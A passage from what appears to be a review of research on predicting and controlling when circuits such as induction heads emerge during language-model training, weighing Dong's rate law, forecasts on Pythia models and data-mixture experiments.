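where $N$ is the number of places in the network where the circuit could form, $\nu$ is how often an attempt occurs, and $\sigma(c)$ grows with the share $c$ of the data that rewards the circuit. $K$ is the number of missing parts, $\beta$ sets how much each one slows things down, and $D$ is the rate at which the circuit breaks up again. The exponential comes from assuming that the parts have to fall into place together and independently. If each does so with probability $q$, all $K$ do so with probability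 $q^K$.

Dong derives from this that, all else being equal, a circuit with $K$ parts should take $e^{\beta(K-1)}$ times as long to appear as a single part. For induction, the single part is the previous-token head. Dong measured a ratio of 1.241 in five Pythia models, then used it to forecast when induction would appear in six others. If the previous-token head appears at step 1,000, for example, the forecast for induction is step 1,241. All six forecasts were within 25 per cent of the measured step, with a median error of 5 per cent. In OLMo-1B, which has a different architecture and different training data, the ratio was 1.244.

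A second version used only one attention score at step 512, before any of the models showed induction. Its median error was 12.8 per cent. Dong presents the results as a counterexample to the conclusion of Lavie and co-authors and Baherwani and co-authors that the timing of such jumps is unpredictable or depends on the random starting weights.

The result is less impressive than the error suggests. All these models had finished training long before, so Dong was dating past events without having looked at them, which is weaker than forecasting a run in progress. Five of the six test models were versions of Pythia trained on data with duplicates removed. The models share a schedule, so induction may appear at nearly the same step in all of them, and predicting the average date from the first five models might work about as well. Dong also tested 200 randomly chosen heads, whose forecasts were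 off by 42.5 per cent, against 8.7 per cent for the previous-token head. This shows that the choice of head matters, but not that the clock forecasts better than a fixed date.

The precision also depends on how one interpolates between checkpoints. Dong tried three thresholds for deciding that a head had appeared and two interpolation methods, and the median error ranged from 4.4 to 13 per cent.

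The forecast also does little to test the rate law, because it uses one fitted ratio for one type of circuit. Any theory in which induction follows the previous-token head after a proportional delay would give the same dates. Testing the exponential requires varying the number of parts. Dong did this directly for two to four parts, and acknowledges that a straight line fits those measurements about as well as an exponential.

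One of the toy experiments shows how difficult such a test can be. The network had to output the sum of the previous $K$ tokens, ignoring multiples of 64, so $K$ was meant to be the number of parts. The typical learning time rose from 300 steps for $K = 2$ to 1,738 for $K = 3$, but then fell to 962 for $K = 6$. If two successive tokens both follow the rule, subtracting one sum from the other gives

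$$s_t = 2s_{t-1} - s_{t-K-1}$$

which needs only two earlier tokens whatever $K$ is. Dong checked the predictions where this shortcut fails, confirmed that the networks used it for $K = 3$ and $K = 4$, and withdrew the affected measurements as evidence for the exponential.

In a replacement task, the network had to determine whether an odd number of $K$ selected bits were on. Knowing only some of these bits does not help at all. Dong first trained some of the parts and then measured how long the rest took. Circuits with three, four and five parts, each missing three, took 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps. This fits the idea that the time depends only on the missing parts. But the statistical uncertainty was large, and a range from about 1,300 to 8,000 steps was compatible with all three results.

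The theory also limits how precise a forecast can be. Dong found that when many parts are missing, the waiting time becomes nearly memoryless, so having already waited a long time does not make success any closer. With an average wait of 1,000 steps, one run in ten would then succeed before step 105 and one in ten only after step 2,300, so nobody could predict accurately when a single run would succeed. The small errors for Pythia suggest that induction forms much more regularly there, which agrees with the low value of $\beta$, about 0.23, that Dong estimates for real models.

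| Source | Forecast | Tested on | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notsawo and colleagues | whether a network generalises by step 10,000 | small transformers on arithmetic | final accuracy over the same settings |
| Xu | that a shrinking gap precedes grokking | small transformers on arithmetic, brackets and commands | runs without weight decay |
| Dong | the step at which induction appears | six Pythia models and OLMo-1B, all already trained | forecasts from random heads |

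Xu and Dong each published alone in 2026, and no independent group appears to have repeated any of these three forecasts. In a convincing repetition, researchers would publish the predicted step before the run reached it and compare their forecast with baselines that include a fixed date and a prediction from the training settings.

### Bringing a jump forward or preventing it

Dong's stronger evidence comes from changing the training data. Dong continued training Pythia models on plain text, then switched at a chosen step to a mixture that included passages of repeated tokens, which a model can predict better by induction. Induction appeared after the switch in all ten runs with enough repeated passages. In the 70-million-parameter model, induction appeared in none of 12 runs where repeated passages made up 26 per cent of the data or less, but in four of five runs at 28 per cent.

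Larger batches did not help below this threshold. At a share of 20 per cent, induction failed to form even when each step processed eight times as many tokens. Dong argues that the rest of the text keeps pulling attention elsewhere, so more of the same mixture strengthens the pull towards induction and the pull away from it equally. In the toy tasks, a threshold appeared only when the network could always learn more from the other material. Diluting the target with random tokens, which the network cannot learn to predict, made no difference.

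The exact threshold cannot apply to ordinary pretraining. Dong's networks, starting from random weights, formed no induction heads in 16,000 steps of plain text, whereas Pythia and the models of Olsson and colleagues formed them from ordinary text without added passages. Either the threshold is much lower in those runs, or natural repetition in the text provides enough of the signal. Dong claims only that the form of the law carries over, not its numerical values.

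Delaying the switch too long also made induction harder to learn. The 70-million-parameter model needed about 506 steps to acquire induction when the switch came at the start, and about 1,110 when it came after 600 or 1,200 steps of plain text. When the switch came after 3,600 steps, induction did not appear within another 4,400. The validation loss had fallen smoothly all along, so it did not show that the model was losing the ability to learn this circuit.

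Dong restored learning in all six runs by resetting the weights that compute queries and keys, but in none by resetting the value and output weights of the attention heads. This agrees well with the experiments of Gopalani and Hu and of Zucchet and colleagues, in which learning where to attend was the slow step. The damage also resembles the effect of a critical period, except that its location in the network is known and it can be repaired.

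These experiments meet the second of Biderman and colleagues' standards, at least for one circuit in small models, but only begin to meet the third. Dong chose when the jump happened by adding data that directly exercise the ability. This was possible because researchers know what induction is and what text it helps predict, but for most properties developers know neither. Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should show women in each profession as often as they appear in employment statistics. Matching those proportions in the training images does not achieve this, and neither does any existing training method.
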